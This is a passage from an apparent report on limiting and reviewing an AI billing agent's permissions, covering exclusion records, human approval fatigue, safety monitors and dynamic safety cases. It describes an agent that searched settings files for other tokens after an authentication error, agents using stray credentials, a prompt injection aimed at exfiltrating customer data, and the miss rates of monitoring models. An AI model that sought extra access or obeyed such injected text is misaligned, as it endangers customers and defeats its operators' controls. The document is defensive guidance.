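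AC-6 also requires whoever wants to keep the access to show that it is still needed. According to the discussion reproduced in *AC-6 Least Privilege*, organisations review privileges periodically and take corrective action if they can't confirm that the need still exists. The billing company can therefore withdraw the delete permission if it can't confirm that the agent needs it, even if nobody has shown that the permission is dangerous.

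*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends limiting an agent's access to the exact resources, operations and times that a task requires, and having credentials expire when the job is complete. The guidance, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that might rule out the billing agent, which reads personal data and pays out money.

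NIST's August 2026 blog post, *Back to the Future*, warns that even an agent with strictly limited access may find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access. NIST plans more publications on how agents should identify themselves and get access.

Many companies don't seem ready to follow this advice. In an October 2026 survey by Delinea, which sells identity security products, 42% of IT and security leaders said they had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports that some of these organisations wait for an audit or rely on employees to disconnect the tool. The figure is only a rough guide because Delinea benefits if companies worry about this.

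### How Android resets unused permissions

Android, Google's phone software, already removes unused access automatically. Since Android 11, it has reset an app's permissions if nobody uses the app for a few months. *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices* (Visontay and Jiang, 2021) announced that Google would extend this to phones running versions as old as Android 6. The reset covers permissions that an app has to ask the user for, so the app can ask again if it needs them.

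Google also allows for mistakes. It exempts some business apps, and developers of apps that work in the background can ask users to switch the reset off. Android 12 added "hibernation", which also stops unused apps from running. The Android Open Source Project describes hibernation as reversible because the user gets a notification and can wake the app by opening it.

A Google spokesperson confirmed to The Register (2021) that the company deliberately left "a few months" undefined so that nobody could use an exact figure to get around the rule. A personal blog post, *Android 12*, reports a setting of 7,776,000,000 milliseconds, exactly 90 days, on one phone. Agents can defeat a threshold without anyone intending it. If the billing company runs a monthly health check that calls every tool, they will all look needed.

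Android's rule would do little for the billing agent, because it depends on whether people use the app, not on whether the app uses each permission. The agent works every day, so it would keep all 31 unused operations. A company needs to apply the time limit to each permission separately. Removing a permission by mistake is also more serious for an agent, because a phone user can restore it with one tap, while an agent working at night may have nobody to ask.

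### Failed tasks and emergencies

Some tasks will fail when access is removed. An agent may then look for another way to finish, which can be worse than the failure. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one case from the company's internal incident log in which a coding agent got an authentication error and began searching settings files for other access tokens. A company that withdraws a permission should therefore search for stray credentials at the same time and give the agent an easy way to hand the task to a person.

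Removing unused access can also make an emergency worse. Suppose a fault issues 3,000 duplicate refunds on a Sunday, and the billing agent can't cancel them because the company withdrew that permission after the agent had never used it. Most of the money may be gone before a clerk can cancel the refunds on Monday.

This is a reason to prepare emergency access rather than leave the permission on all year. The company could set up a separate account for cancelling refunds. It would stay disabled until the engineer on call enables it, then switch off automatically after four hours. SIMP's *NIST 800-53 Rev4*, a copy of an older edition of the NIST catalogue, includes a control under which systems automatically remove or disable emergency accounts after a set time. The company should also practise using the account, or it may discover on the Sunday that the account doesn't work.

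### Approval requests that people stop reading

A company can require a person to approve each use of a permission instead of removing it. This works only if the person reads the requests, and there is now good evidence that people often don't.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked users before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users accepted 97% of these requests. Anthropic had reported 93% earlier that year. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

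In a more convincing controlled test, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were in a practice environment, so they had less to lose than people working on their own projects, but a reviewer who misses most clearly dangerous commands is still a weak control.

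People also avoid permission requests. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let at least some commands run without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. If a company replaces broad access with constant requests, its staff may therefore restore the broad access themselves.

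Anthropic's alternative is "auto mode", in which a separate model checks actions and blocks those that look dangerous. It blocked 89% of the commands in the test. In the earlier evaluation, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. These are Anthropic's figures for its own product, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. A checking model reduces the risk, but it sometimes misses dangerous actions, so using one doesn't justify leaving deletion out of the assessment.

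Asking people fewer, broader questions seems to help. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they saw, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some plans are poor, but the difference suggests that people read them. To reduce what it calls consent fatigue, NIST mentions approved "flight plans", which let a person agree to a set of actions in advance.

Suppose the company required a clerk to approve every refund and address change by the billing agent, and there were 20,000 a year. The clerk would get about 80 each working day, and by the afternoon would probably be approving them without reading. If the company required approval only for erasing a customer's records, and 60 customers a year asked for this, the clerk would get about one request a week and could check each one properly.

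### What an exclusion record should contain

When a company excludes an item, it should record enough for someone who wasn't involved to check the decision a year later. The record needs to include the item, the reason for excluding it, the evidence, the assumptions, an owner, an expiry date and the events that would reopen the decision.

The excluded item should be more specific than "email", because replying to a customer and sending a document to a stranger are different risks. The ground for excluding it should be something like "no credential permits it" or "too minor", with "never used" only as supporting evidence. The owner should be a person with the authority to switch the access off.

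The assumptions need the most detail. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper mainly about robots, recommends specifying five things for each condition that a system monitors: the assumption, the signal that tests it, the threshold at which the assumption stops holding, the response and its deadline, and the person or body responsible. An assumption without a signal is easy to forget. The assumption "the database refuses delete commands" is much more useful if a program tries to delete a dummy record every night and alerts an engineer if the deletion succeeds.

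The record should also include measurements, not just pass-or-fail results. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) points out that a decision to release a system doesn't show how close the system came to failing. Suppose the company excludes accidental changes to invoices as too minor because it can restore a backup within an hour. If it records only "passed" for each restore test, nobody will notice that restoring took 20 minutes in January, 40 in April and 58 in July.

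### What should reopen an exclusion

| Trigger | Example for the billing agent | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The supplier replaces the model | Anything that depends on the model's behaviour, including the clean log |
| New tool | The agent can now run its own programs | The 17 operations that no tool could carry out |
| Changed credential | An administrator gives the agent a broader role | Anything excluded because the token didn't permit it |
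| Larger scale | The number of runs rises tenfold | Estimates of likelihood and total loss |
| Incident | Another company's agent finds a stray token | Every exclusion that makes the same assumption |
| Expiry | The date in the record arrives | Whether the assumptions still hold |

A new law or safety standard can be a trigger too, as *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) notes for self-driving vehicles.

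A trigger reopens only the exclusions that the change affects, and the record shows which those are. A new model has no effect on a database rule that refuses every delete command, but it undermines every exclusion that depends on the log. If there are 31 such exclusions, the supplier releases a model every three months and reviewing each one takes two hours, maintaining them would take about 250 hours a year. Withdrawing the 25 operations for which the company never built a tool would leave 6 exclusions and cut that to about 50 hours, which may be reason enough to withdraw them.

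The company should finish the review before it makes a planned change, such as installing a new model. The EU's code requires this of the largest developers. After an incident, the company should restrict the access before it investigates. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends rules that automatically reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

The expiry date covers changes that nobody at the company notices, such as a supplier adding a service to an existing key. AWS recommends reviewing high-risk agents more often than low-risk ones, and sending an alert immediately when someone changes an agent's permissions. The company could also make the permission expire on the same date as the exclusion, so the agent loses the access if everyone forgets the review.

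### Dynamic safety cases

Developers usually write a safety case before release. In a dynamic safety case, they connect the claims to measurements that continue after release. Cârlan and colleagues proposed this for advanced AI in 2024, borrowing a method used for self-driving vehicles.

The method uses safety performance indicators from UL 4600, a vehicle safety standard. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) explains that each indicator has a threshold and is tied to a specific claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds and the developer has to address that part of the argument.

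For example, the billing company might claim that its agent never sends one customer's documents to another. It could count confirmed leaks, with a threshold of one, but a leak has already done harm by the time it is counted. The company should also count the attempts that its email rule blocks. Three blocked attempts in a week would be a sign, before any data leaves the company, that somebody is attacking the agent or that a new model behaves differently.

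If no indicator crosses its threshold, the company knows only that the things it chose to measure are within bounds. The monitoring can also break, or produce so many alerts that people ignore them, as Knight's staff did with 97 emails. If the original argument left out a route to the database, no indicator will cover that route.

Indicators are harder to choose for what a model can do. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The argument depends partly on the model's limited awareness of its own situation. The reviewers point out that such awareness also makes products more useful, so the developer will be trying to increase it. They want the safety case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it. Before training its next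 model, a developer can do this by setting a test score at which the exclusion ends.

### Three decisions for the billing agent

The company removes the agent's ability to delete customer records by withdrawing the delete permission from its token and giving the query tool a read-only login. Customers sometimes have a right to erasure, so a clerk handles those requests with a separate tool, using a credential that covers one customer's record and expires after ten minutes. The company then tries to delete a test record with each of the agent's credentials. If every attempt fails and no other agent will delete records on request, the company can exclude deletion by the agent from the risk assessment. It still has to assess the risk that a clerk erases the wrong customer's record.

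**The company should restrict the tool that emails documents to outside addresses and keep it in the assessment.** The agent has never used this tool, but suppose the accounts department says that about 200 customers a year phone to ask for the service. The company keeps the tool and adds a rule outside the model that blocks the agent from sending anything except a customer's own invoices, to an address that customer has confirmed on the company's website. A hidden instruction to email 500 customers' details to a fake accountant would then fail. The company still can't exclude the tool from the assessment, because someone who has taken over a customer's account could confirm a false address. If nobody had wanted the service, the company should have disconnected the tool, which would also have removed its description from the model's input.

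**Permission to read the archive of old invoices can be granted for two weeks a year and excluded from the assessment for the rest.** The auditors need the archive every January. A ten-week log has only about a 19% chance of including any given date, so it isn't surprising that the agent hasn't used this permission. A rule like Android's, which removes permissions after 90 days without use, would remove this one every spring, and the January job would fail.

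Permanent access is hard to justify, though. Reading can't damage the archive, but it holds years of customers' private data that an attacker might want. The company therefore grants access from January 5 to January 18 and removes it automatically. It includes the archive in the assessment for those two weeks, and runs the job in a separate session that reads no customer messages and can't send anything outside the company. For the other 50 weeks, the record might look like this:

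| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Reading the invoice archive between January 19 and January 4 |
| Ground | None of the agent's credentials permits it |
| Evidence | On January 19, an engineer tried to read the archive with every credential, and the system refused each time |
| Assumptions | Access ended on time; no other agent will fetch archived invoices on request |
| Monitoring | One successful read by any agent alerts the engineer on call, who suspends that agent's token within 15 minutes |
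| Owner | The head of accounts systems |
| Expiry | January 4 |
| Reopen early if | Someone changes the agent's credentials, connects a new tool or agent, or moves the archive, or if an incident involves the archive |
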